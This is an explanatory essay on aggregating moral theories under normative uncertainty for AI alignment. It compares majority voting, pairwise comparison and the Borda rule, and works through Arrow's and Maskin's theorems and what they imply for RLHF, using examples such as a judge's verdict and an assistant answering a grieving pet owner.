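# Limits and trade-offs of majority, pairwise and Borda aggregation for normative uncertainty in AI alignment

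## What does it mean to put moral theories to a vote?

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or value is correct, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. One family of proposals for acting under it treats each moral theory as a voter. Each theory ranks the available actions and is weighted by how plausible it seems, and a voting rule turns the weighted rankings into a decision. Philosophers developed this idea for individual people, but it also matters for AI because developers have to decide how a system will behave long before anyone knows which moral theory is correct.

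*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. In one of its examples, a pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and the owner asks the AI assistant whether they could have done something differently. Suppose the assistant can give one of three answers. The blunt answer is that an earlier visit to the vet would probably have saved the animal. The framed answer is also true, but it emphasises that hindsight makes things clear that were not clear at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. The comforting answer is that nobody could have done anything, which is false.

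Moral views differ on how to rank these answers. Under a strict duty of candour, the blunt answer ranks first, then the framed one, then the falsehood. If only the owner's suffering counts, the order is plausibly reversed. If kindness matters most within the limits of honesty, the framed answer ranks first, then the blunt one, then the falsehood. Anthropic favours the framed answer, and its document rules out even white lies. A designer with less settled views might put 40% on candour, 35% on suffering and 25% on honest kindness (invented figures).

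Those percentages are credences, the decision-maker's degrees of belief in each theory on a scale from 0 to 1. The three answers form the option set, from which the decision-maker chooses. A system's alignment target is the standard of behaviour that developers train or instruct it to meet. Anthropic's document is one, since the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to act well under "moral uncertainty and disagreement", but generally prefers cultivated judgement to strict decision procedures. It also grants that clear procedures are more transparent and predictable, and make violations easier to identify. Philosophers have tried to write down a clear procedure for acting under moral uncertainty.

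### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The standard proposal copies the usual treatment of risk. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Multiply each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness of A = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

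Here C(T₁) is the credence in theory T₁ and CW₁(A) is the score that T₁ gives to option A. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) applies this rule to an AI system. The inputs include a set of possible actions, a set of theories and a credence function.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) motivate the proposal in *Moral Uncertainty*, its main book-length defence, with the example of a doctor called Susan. She has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would leave Anne alive at half of full welfare (50) or cure Charlotte completely (100). Splitting it would leave each of them at 49. Susan is certain that welfare should be added up, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

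| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting wins by a wide margin, although Susan is certain that it is not the best option. On either view, it falls only a point or two short of the best option, while each alternative risks a loss of about 50 points.

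The book's main argument for the rule is that moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty. Imagine someone who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person in the morally relevant sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might need to spend considerable effort finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. Even if moral truths are necessary truths, as one could object, it can still make sense to assign them probabilities. The thousandth digit of pi is also a necessary truth, yet for someone who hasn't worked it out, 10 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

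The philosophers Weatherson, Harman and Hedden reject the whole enterprise. They hold that what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on her beliefs about them, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls externalism. They may be right about one sense of "ought", but their view is little help to a designer who does not know which principles are true.

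### Where the numbers run out

Susan's calculation works because both of her views measure welfare in the same units. Many moral disagreements are less convenient.

A merely ordinal theory ranks options but does not say by how much one is better than another. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics is plausibly such a theory. On their reading, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask, even roughly, whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help.

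The case of the pet shows how the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose each view's first choice gets 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0. With the credences above, the framed answer wins with an expected score of 1.25, ahead of the blunt answer at 1.05 and the comforting falsehood at 0.70. If the candour view's first choice gets 10 points instead of 2, the blunt answer wins with 4.25. Yet the candour view's ranking hasn't changed, and if the view is merely ordinal, the new numbers represent it just as well as the old ones did.

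A standard way to determine how much better one option is than another, according to a moral theory, is to use the theory's ranking of gambles. Suppose a utilitarian theory ranks saving one person for certain equally with a coin toss between saving two people and saving nobody. Then, on that theory, the difference in value between saving nobody and saving one person is the same as between saving one and saving two. This method works only if the theory's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, continuity, requires that for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as choiceworthy as the middle one. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's ethics violates at least that axiom.

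It is less clear that every theory with strict prohibitions must be merely ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method for representing an absolute ban on killing with ordinary numbers. The method caps the value of saving lives at 100, however many lives are at stake, and scores killing an innocent person at −1000. Killing someone for certain is then never permissible, but taking a risk of up to 10% of doing so can be, if enough lives depend on it. The method's drawbacks include extreme risk aversion near the cap, and a Kantian may well not recognise the result as Kant's view. Still, it suggests that whether a theory is merely ordinal depends partly on how one chooses to model it.

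An AI model that classifies actions can attach a probability between 0 and 1 to each label. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* warns against using this probability as the score in the formula, because a probability is not itself a degree of choiceworthiness. A model can assign a 99% probability to the label "wrong" for a white lie even if the lie is not very wrong. For models based on ordinal theories, the paper therefore treats the outputs only as a ranking.

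The other obstacle would remain even if every theory came with proper magnitudes. A weighted sum also requires intertheoretic comparisons, which compare how much is at stake according to different moral theories. A theory based on rights implies that it would be wrong to kill one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism implies that it would be wrong not to. MacAskill and colleagues find no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake, and without one it is hard to see how to work it out. Multiplying all the rights theory's scores by a thousand would not change its ranking of options or the relative gaps between them, but it would make the theory overwhelm utilitarianism in a weighted sum.

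Several philosophers thought this problem could not be solved. Edward Gracely concluded in 1996 that it is meaningless to weigh the importance rival theories attach to an act, and that one should just follow the theory most likely to be right. The book reports that Derek Parfit called the problem fatal. Theories that share a value can sometimes be compared, however. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, a unit of welfare can serve as their common measure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this approach offers no obvious way to compare, say, utilitarian and Kantian theories.

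MacAskill and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and that when they are, one should still maximise expected choiceworthiness. They argue against the pessimists that a single rule need not cover every case, because the right procedure depends on how much information the theories provide. They propose voting for cases where the theories provide only rankings.

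### Theories as voters

People hold elections with ordinary ranked ballots even though these have both of these gaps. A ranked ballot gives an order without distances, and it doesn't show whether one voter cares more than another. Social choice theory studies how to combine many individuals' preferences into one collective ranking, and its results also apply when theories replace individuals.

| Election | Normative uncertainty | The case of the pet |
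|---|---|---|
| Voters | Moral theories | Candour, suffering, honest kindness |
| Voting weights | Credences | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Candidates | Option set | Blunt, framed and comforting answers |
| A voter's ranking | A theory's ranking by choiceworthiness | For candour: blunt, framed, comforting |
| Voting rule | Rule for deciding under normative uncertainty | Majority voting, pairwise comparison or the Borda rule |
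| Social ranking | Appropriateness ordering | The answers in order, all views considered |

In the technical sense used here, one option is more "appropriate" than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. Being appropriate is different from being right according to some theory. For example, splitting the vial is the appropriate choice for Susan even though both of her theories count it as slightly wrong.

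In this analogy, expected choiceworthiness corresponds to utilitarianism in social choice, which adds up everyone's welfare and so requires welfare to be measurable and comparable between people. The voting rules in the table require less information.

MacAskill and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect in two places. The easier one to fix is that people usually have one vote each, while theories deserve unequal weight, since a decision-maker may find one far more credible than another. The solution is to weight votes by credence, much as votes at a shareholders' meeting are weighted by shares. These weights change as the decision-maker learns, a complication that ordinary elections rarely have.

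The more serious difference is in the information being combined. Social choice theorists generally assume that all voters supply the same kind, either rankings or measurable degrees of welfare. A morally uncertain agent may have to combine a utilitarian theory that gives precise magnitudes with a Kantian theory that gives none. Tarsney argues in *Vive la Différence?* that theories vary much more than this contrast suggests. Some might only sort options into permissible and impermissible. Others might rank options by one value and use a second only to break ties, or allow for infinite value. Common-sense morality probably mixes several of these structures. Few aggregation rules can handle all of them. Expected choiceworthiness cannot use a bare ranking, because one cannot multiply a position in a ranking by a probability. A rule that considers only which option is most likely to be best can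 use a theory with magnitudes, but it discards most of them.

Reducing every theory to a ranking before the vote loses information, as Susan's case shows. Her two theories have equal credence and rank the options in exactly opposite orders, so there is no majority for splitting the vial over either alternative. The rankings also omit that splitting it is nearly the best option on both views. Tarsney considers this kind of reduction and the opposite strategy of enriching the poorer theories, but tentatively prefers to aggregate in several stages. He calls that the least bad of the three, which suggests that the problem is still open.

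In AI alignment, the voters are sometimes theories and sometimes people. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), ethical theories compete for influence over the actions of a single agent that learns from rewards. The paper credits Bogosian (2017) with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, though without concrete algorithms or experiments. Other researchers start from people who disagree about how a system should behave, and use social choice to combine their judgements. The two literatures have begun to overlap. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on moral credences for value alignment, cites both MacAskill's original article on normative uncertainty as a voting problem and a position paper arguing that social choice should guide the handling of diverse human feedback.

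The arithmetic is the same in both settings. If we replace the designer's credences with 1,000 people, of whom 400 rank the three answers as the candour view does, 350 as the suffering view does and 250 as the view of honest kindness does, 60% still favour the framed answer over the blunt one. Any rule that uses only weights and rankings must give the same result for the crowd as for the undecided designer.

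## Why do the rules disagree, and why can none meet every demand?

Majority voting, pairwise comparison and the Borda rule all use the theories' rankings and the credence in each theory, but they differ in how much of each ranking they use.

Majority voting uses only first places. An option's score is the total credence in the theories that rank it best:

M(A) = sum of C(T) over the theories T that rank A first

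The option with the highest score wins, even if that score is below one half. In the case of the pet, this is the blunt answer, with 0.40. When the voters are theories, philosophers call the rule My Favourite Option, because it selects the option most likely to be the best one. My Favourite Theory, which follows the single theory with the highest credence, often gives the same answer but can differ when several less credible theories share a first choice. (Voting theorists usually call majority voting "plurality rule" and keep "majority rule" for contests between two options.)

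Pairwise comparison takes the options two at a time and asks which has more credence behind it:

P(A, B) = sum of C(T) over the theories T that rank A above B

Option A beats option B if P(A, B) is larger than P(B, A). An option that beats every other option is the Condorcet winner. In the case of the pet, the framed answer is the Condorcet winner because it beats the blunt answer by 0.60 to 0.40 and the comforting falsehood by 0.65 to 0.35. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, so a usable rule needs a further procedure for choosing an option when that happens. A Condorcet extension is a rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

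The Borda rule uses every position in every ranking:

B(A) = sum over all theories T of C(T) × (number of options that T ranks below A)

With three options and no ties, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. These are the first set of numbers used in the pet case, and with them the framed answer wins with a score of 1.25. MacAskill and colleagues also subtract the number of options that the theory ranks above the option being scored, so that a theory with many ties has as much voting power as any other. Without ties, their version ranks the options in the same order.

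The Borda score has a second form, which makes the comparison with the pairwise method easier. Each option that a theory ranks below A is one contest in which that theory supports A. An option's Borda score is therefore its total support across all its pairwise contests:

B(A) = sum of P(A, X) over all other options X

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on combining human feedback, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) define the score as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. If every alternative is equally likely to be drawn, this probability is B(A) divided by the number of alternatives. Pairwise comparison and the Borda rule can therefore use the same table of head-to-head results, but pairwise comparison uses the winner of each contest, while the Borda rule adds up the support.

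### With two options there is nothing to disagree about

If A and B are the only options, ranking A first, ranking A above B, and ranking A above one option are all the same thing, so M(A), P(A, B) and B(A) are equal. Maskin (2025) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that almost all common voting rules reduce to majority rule in this case.

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only voting rule for two options that meets three conditions. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if voters exchange preferences. Neutrality requires the rule to treat the options alike, so that swapping their names swaps the result. Positive responsiveness requires that an option that gains support does not fall in the collective ranking, and that it wins if the two options were previously tied.

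May's theorem needs a small adjustment because theories have unequal credences. We can divide the credence into 100 equal shares and treat each share as a voter. Anonymity then means that only the number of shares on each side can matter. Neutrality means that a 50–50 split must be a tie, because swapping the names of the options would leave the situation unchanged. Positive responsiveness means that if one option then gains a share, it wins, and further gains cannot reverse this.

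My Favourite Theory fails this test even with two options. It selects the blunt answer over the framed one, although 60 of the 100 shares favour the framed answer. Those 60 shares are split between two theories, and if one theory held them all, the framed answer would win. May's anonymity condition, applied to shares of credence, rules out this dependence on how the shares are grouped.

### Three options, three winners

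Once there is a third option, the rules can disagree completely. In the following constructed example, five moral theories rank options A, B and C.

| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 12% | A, B, C |
| 29% | A, C, B |
| 40% | B, C, A |
| 8% | C, A, B |
| 11% | C, B, A |

The next table shows the calculations in percentage points of credence.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 12 + 29 = **41** | 40 | 8 + 11 = 19 |
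| Support against A | – | 40 + 11 = 51 | 40 + 8 + 11 = 59 |
| Support against B | 12 + 29 + 8 = 49 | – | 29 + 8 + 11 = 48 |
| Support against C | 12 + 29 = 41 | 12 + 40 = 52 | – |
| Borda score | 49 + 41 = 90 | 51 + 52 = 103 | 59 + 48 = **107** |

Majority voting selects A, which has the most first places. B is the Condorcet winner, since it beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 52 to 48. The Borda rule selects C.

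The last places help explain this. Theories with 51% of the credence rank A last, which majority voting ignores. B narrowly wins both of its pairwise contests, but theories with 37% of the credence rank it last. C has few first places, but theories with only 12% rank it last. It loses narrowly to B and beats A by 18 points, and under the Borda rule the large win outweighs the small loss.

MacAskill and colleagues compare this kind of case to a tennis tournament. One player wins every match, each time in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to her by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. A Condorcet extension gives the title to the undefeated player, while the Borda rule gives it to the other. MacAskill and colleagues see some merit in both answers and think it is not obvious which approach is right for moral uncertainty. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes the Borda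 rule as favouring the compromise answer to which no group strongly objects. It also reports the classic criticism that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

Each of the three rules was applied correctly, so the example cannot show which one is best. It would be more useful to list what a good rule should do and look for a rule that does all of it. The economist Kenneth Arrow tried this around 1950 and found that no rule could meet even a short list of plausible requirements.

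### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that turn a set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. The collective ranking must be transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. He imposed four conditions, which have direct counterparts for moral theories.

| Condition | In an election | Under normative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule produces a collective ranking whatever the voters' preferences are | The rule orders the options by appropriateness whatever the moral theories imply |
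| Pareto principle | If every voter prefers A to B, A comes above B | If every theory under consideration ranks A above B, A is more appropriate than B |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two | What theories imply about a third option makes no difference to whether A is more appropriate than B |
| Nondictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want | There is no theory whose ranking always prevails, whatever the other theories imply |

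By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of voters. The theorem still applies when credences are unequal, because none of the conditions requires voters to have equal weight. The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner, which is often all an AI system needs.

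Independence is the condition that most needs a defence. In the pet case, it means that the choice between the blunt and the framed answer cannot depend on how bad the comforting falsehood is under each theory. That seems reasonable, since the falsehood isn't part of that choice. But the condition only covers changes in how a fixed list of options is ranked, not the addition or removal of options.

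The proof shows that any rule that meets the first three conditions must have a dictator. A group of theories is decisive over A and B if the rule ranks A above B whenever every theory in the group does, regardless of how the other theories rank them.

The first step shows that a group of theories that is decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair. Suppose the rule ranks A above B whenever the whole group does, even if all the other theories disagree. Let the group rank A above B above C, and every other theory rank B above both A and C. The rule then ranks A above B. It also ranks B above C by the Pareto principle, because all the theories do. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. The theories outside the group could have ranked A and C in either order, and by independence only the rankings of A and C can affect this result, so the group is decisive over that pair too.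 Repeating the argument with other options covers every pair.

The second step shrinks the group. All the theories together are decisive, by the Pareto principle. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts and consider these rankings:

- one part of the group ranks A above B above C
- the other part ranks B above C above A
- all theories outside the group rank C above A above B

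The whole group ranks B above C, so B comes out above C. If A also comes out above C, the part that ranks A first has prevailed against everyone else on that pair, so by the first step it is decisive over every pair. If A does not, B must come out above A by transitivity, so the part that ranks B first has prevailed alone on that pair and is likewise decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive theory, which is a dictator.

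The first step depends mainly on independence, which extends a result about one carefully chosen set of rankings to every set. The second step relies on three rankings that are rotations of one another, the standard example of a cycle in pairwise comparison.

### What each rule gives up

My Favourite Theory gives up nondictatorship. As long as the credences stay fixed, the most credible theory's ranking decides every pair of options, however much credence the opposing theories have. If the candour view led with 40% credence, its ranking would prevail even if the theories with the other 60% all disagreed. A different theory can take the lead when the credences shift, so "dictator" is a little misleading over a longer period. My Favourite Theory meets Arrow's other conditions trivially, since its collective ranking is just one theory's ranking.

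Majority voting violates independence. In the example with three winners, suppose the theory with 11% credence moves B from second place to first, so that its ranking becomes B, C, A. B now has 51% of the first places and overtakes A, even though every theory ranks A and B in the same order as before. The only change is that the 11% theory now ranks B above C.

Pairwise comparison meets the independence condition because the contest between A and B depends only on how the theories rank A against B. But it can violate transitivity. If three equally credible theories hold the three rotated rankings from Arrow's proof, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Maskin classifies this as a failure of unrestricted domain, since the rule then produces no ranking. A Condorcet extension can use a further procedure to produce one, but Arrow's theorem implies that it must then violate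 another condition, typically independence.

The Borda rule always yields a transitive ranking, because it orders the options by a numerical score. It also satisfies the Pareto principle, and it has no dictator if the credence is reasonably spread out. But it violates independence. Suppose the theory with 8% credence changes its ranking from C, A, B to C, B, A. B gains 8 points and overtakes C by 111 to 107. The winner changes from C to B because one theory now ranks A below B, even though every theory still ranks B and C in the same order as before.

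### Ways out

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, which is more than a rule needs to do if actual disagreements are more orderly. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that pairwise comparison then produces no cycles and that the median voter's favourite wins.

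The pet example has this structure. The answers run from blunt through framed to comforting, and each view ranks answers lower the further they are from its favourite on either side. This rules out a cycle, and the framed answer wins because the credence-weighted median view favours it.

It would be risky to count on single-peaked rankings in general. One theory might judge options by need, another by merit and another by overall benefit, and there is no obvious line along which all three would arrange them. No such line exists in the example with three winners, because single-peaked rankings of three options never put the middle one last, and each of A, B and C comes last according to some theory.

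Another way to avoid Arrow's problem is to use strength of preference. If magnitudes are comparable across theories, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a transitive ranking, and whether A scores higher than B does not depend on C. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that magnitudes measurable only within each theory do not help. If a theory's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, its scores for A and B alone show only which is higher. The size of the gap has meaning only relative to the theory's other scores, which cannot be used under independence, so Arrow's impossibility result still applies.

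Maskin proposes to relax independence itself, but only as far as necessary. He thinks the condition's main purpose is to stop candidates from splitting each other's vote. In his example, inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Trump has the most first places, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's 25% instead put Kasich first and Rubio last, Kasich wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about Trump and Kasich.

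Independence prevents such reversals, but it also forbids using a third option's position as evidence of how strongly a theory prefers one option to another. The theory that switched from C, A, B to C, B, A at first placed A between C and B, which suggests a larger gap between C and B than when the two were neighbours. Maskin shows that this inference is valid on average if nothing known in advance distinguishes the options. For example, if the theory's three scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap is a quarter between neighbours and a half between the top and bottom options.

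His modified independence condition therefore allows the collective order of two options to depend on how each voter orders them and how many other options that voter places between them. This still rules out majority voting. In the primary example, Rubio moves from above both rivals to below both and is never between them, so the collective order of Trump and Kasich must not change. In the switch from C, A, B to C, B, A, however, A stops being between C and B, so the modified condition allows their collective order to change under the Borda rule.

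Maskin then proves that the Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies modified independence, unrestricted domain, May's three conditions extended to longer lists, continuity and ranking consistency. Ranking consistency means that if separate parts of the electorate each yield the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking is also the top option for the whole electorate. Continuity is a technical condition on where ties occur. Nearly every rule in the literature meets the conditions other than modified independence, so modified independence is what distinguishes the Borda rule. Together, the conditions imply the Pareto principle and nondictatorship.

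The three rotated rankings show how the proof starts. Suppose the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B each have a third of the weight. If A came out above B, neutrality and anonymity would also put B above C and C above A, which violates transitivity. So A and B must tie, although two thirds of the weight favours A. If only these three rankings occur, positive responsiveness then puts A above B exactly when more than two thirds of the weight favours A over B. The Borda rule has the same threshold, because the one ranking that favours B places it two positions above A, while the other two place A only one position above B. This may look like a drawback, since A would come out below B even with 60% of the weight favouring A over B.

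The theorem also depends on its less prominent assumptions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three options that satisfy modified independence, May's conditions and the Pareto principle but are far from the Borda rule. The theorem's ranking consistency assumption excludes them. Independence can also be weakened in other ways. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, combine a version called Coherent IIA with five widely satisfied conditions and arrive at a different method for deciding when one candidate defeats another. Someone who finds Arrow's condition too strict therefore need not accept the Borda rule.

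Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many voters by adding a new condition that the outcome should not be overly sensitive to small changes in preferences. The continuum assumption is less of a problem for moral uncertainty than it seems, because credence can be divided as finely as one likes. A Borda rule with unequal weights would violate anonymity, but treating equal shares of credence as voters avoids this.

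I would be more cautious about the motivation.

 

Inferring strength of preference from position in a ranking assumes that every voter has strengths of preference that the ranking does not show. Merely ordinal theories have none, and those are the theories for which MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule. If Kant's ethics contains no fact about how much worse murder is than lying, placing a third act between them is not evidence of how large the gap is. The theorem still applies to such theories, but the main reason for preferring Maskin's condition to Arrow's does not.

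### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023), an early paper on what Arrow's theorem implies for RLHF, concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process, and that universal alignment by RLHF is impossible.

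The second conclusion relies on a theorem by Sen about private matters, such as the colour of one's own walls. Sen proved that no rule can give even two people the final say over one such matter each and also respect unanimous preferences in every case. Suppose that one person ranks Z above X above Y and has the final say between X and Z, while another ranks X above Y above Z and has the final say between Y and Z. The first person's choice excludes X, and the second's excludes Z. Both prefer X to Y, which excludes Y, so no option remains.

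Mishra adapts this to two people who disagree about whether a model should call a political party fascist, call it not fascist or stay neutral. Sen's theorem still holds, but this example does not illustrate it, because the rankings in the paper create no conflict. The answer "not fascist" violates neither person's rights, and there is no other answer that both people prefer to it.

Mishra's paper contains no new theorem or experiment, but it establishes that any rule for combining annotators' rankings violates one of Arrow's conditions for some possible set of rankings. This does not mean that every rule is undemocratic or that all rules are equally bad. Mishra notes that nondictatorship is a weak demand, since a process that gave two people all the power would satisfy it. The paper's claim about universal alignment also goes further than Sen's theorem. A model could give different users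 different answers on private matters, and the conflict would then arise mainly where users also care about what the model tells other people.

Neither theorem shows how often problems occur. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules and other mechanisms learned from data, notes that classical guarantees typically concern the worst case and can rule out mechanisms that work well on realistic data. It adds that these guarantees can also be too optimistic when conditions change or people behave strategically.

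Mishra's practical recommendation is better supported than the paper's broad conclusions. Mishra recommends that developers disclose the voting rule behind a model, because two companies could collect consistent preferences and still end up with differently aligned systems. In the example with three winners, three companies using different rules would train their models towards A, B and C respectively, even though they started from identical rankings.

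## What does majority voting leave out?

Majority voting is the easiest of the three rules to apply because it requires only each theory's first choice. But it ignores how each theory ranks the other options, which is sometimes most of what matters to the decision.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, Julia, who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, did not commit the murder. A crowd outside wants a conviction, and if she acquits him, they will riot and several people will die. She could also call for a retrial. A later court would then acquit Smith, when a riot would be much less likely. Julia divides her credence between three theories, the last of which is based on duties rather than outcomes.

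| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of utilitarianism | 35% | Guilty, retrial, innocent |
| A variant of common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, innocent, guilty |
| A deontological theory | 31% | Innocent, retrial, guilty |

Both majority rules select "guilty" in Smith's case. My Favourite Theory does so because it follows utilitarianism, and My Favourite Option because "guilty" has the highest chance of being the best verdict. Yet theories with 65% of the credence rank that verdict last, so it loses to each of the other two options by 65 to 35. The retrial also beats "innocent" by 69 to 31, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It has the highest Borda score too, with 134 points against 96 for "innocent" and 70 for "guilty".

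MacAskill and colleagues think that the retrial is clearly the most appropriate choice. Julia is certain that it is at least second best, and it is only one percentage point less likely than a conviction to be the best. Some of the example's force may come from its subject, because most readers will think that convicting an innocent man is terrible, not merely wrong, and merely ordinal theories cannot express that. But the argument still works if we replace the verdicts with letters. Moving a single point of credence from utilitarianism to common-sense morality would make both majority rules choose the retrial, although acquittal's lead over conviction would only go from 65–35 to 66–34. It is hard to see why conviction's one-point lead over the retrial should settle the matter when its thirty-point deficit against acquittal is ignored.

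My Favourite Option is a scoring rule, like the Borda rule, but it gives one point for a first place and nothing for any other. An option that no theory ranks first can therefore never win. MacAskill and colleagues suggest requiring that each place be worth strictly more than the one below it, which excludes My Favourite Option. In the case of the doctor with one vial and two patients, neither majority rule can recommend splitting the drug. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) count this against both rules.

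### Splitting the vote

"Guilty" wins under My Favourite Option only because Julia has two other options. If she could not acquit Smith herself, the common-sense and deontological theories would both favour a retrial, which would win with 65%. When she can acquit him, that 65% splits into 34% and 31%, each less than the 35% for "guilty".

Vote splitting is most troubling when the extra option hardly differs from an existing one. Suppose an AI assistant can either answer a risky question with a warning or decline. Theories with 60% of the credence favour answering, so answering wins. If the designer instead lists two versions of the answer, one with the warning at the start and one with it at the end, those theories may split between the two versions, and declining can win.

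| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 31% | Warning at the start, warning at the end, decline |
| 29% | Warning at the end, warning at the start, decline |
| 40% | Decline, warning at the start, warning at the end |

Declining now wins with 40% of the first-place votes, although no theory's position on whether to answer has changed. In pairwise comparison, each version of the answer still beats declining by 60 to 40.

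Even an answer with a large majority of the credence can lose if that credence is split among several versions of it. If ten equally popular versions divide 90% of the credence, each gets 9% and loses to a single alternative with 10%. This is a practical problem for language models, which can phrase the same answer in countless ways. A developer using majority voting would first have to group the possible outputs into kinds of answer, and the result could depend on how narrow those groups were.

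A run-off between the two leading options would fix both examples. In the first, the retrial would beat the conviction, and in the second, the answer with the warning at the start would beat declining. But a run-off works by using how theories rank options below first place, which is some of the information that majority voting leaves out.

### How many theories are there?

This kind of splitting does not affect My Favourite Theory, because listing a second version of an option does not change which theory has the most credence. However, dividing the theories does cause a problem for it.

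MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours killing, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. She then learns that what she thought of as utilitarianism is really two slightly different theories, and she gives each of them 30%. The non-consequentialist theory now has her highest credence, so under My Favourite Theory she should not kill. Yet both versions of utilitarianism favour killing, so she is still 60% confident that killing is right. Under My Favourite Option, she should kill both before and after the discovery, because that rule adds up the credence of all the theories that favour an option.

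Under My Favourite Theory, a designer who lists "utilitarianism" as one moral theory could end up with a different AI system from a designer who lists three variants of it, even if both have the same overall confidence in utilitarianism. The rule needs a principled way to count theories before it can give a determinate answer.

### The case for following one theory

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in their 2014 paper, *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*. The rule is attractive partly because it requires no intertheoretic comparisons. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) explains why such comparisons look arbitrary. His example compares total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, with average utilitarianism, which divides the sum by the number of people. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being,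 the average view has almost no influence on most choices. He thinks any other exchange rate is arbitrary too, and even less plausible.

My Favourite Theory does not compare magnitudes across theories, which is a good reason to prefer it to maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least if one shares Gustafsson's scepticism about such comparisons. Pairwise comparison and the Borda rule also avoid these comparisons, so this is no reason to prefer My Favourite Theory to them.

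The rule also lets an agent act on a moral view she holds. As Gustafsson notes, many people call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to follow their theory, even though they are not certain it is correct. My Favourite Option always selects an option that is best according to at least one theory, but it can follow different theories in different choices, so a series of its recommendations can be incoherent.

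MacAskill and Ord show this with the case of Ursula, who has nearly equal credence in three theories. The theories rank four options as follows.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| T₂ | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| T₃ | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula starts with A and can swap it for B. T₂ and T₃ favour the swap, so My Favourite Option recommends it. She can then swap B for C, which T₁ and T₂ favour, and finally C for A′, which T₁ and T₃ favour. She ends up with A′, which is worse than A according to all three theories. Philosophers call such a series a money pump or value pump, since someone could repeat it and leave her worse off each time. Under My Favourite Theory, Ursula would follow T₃ throughout, so she would swap A for B and then refuse to swap B for C.

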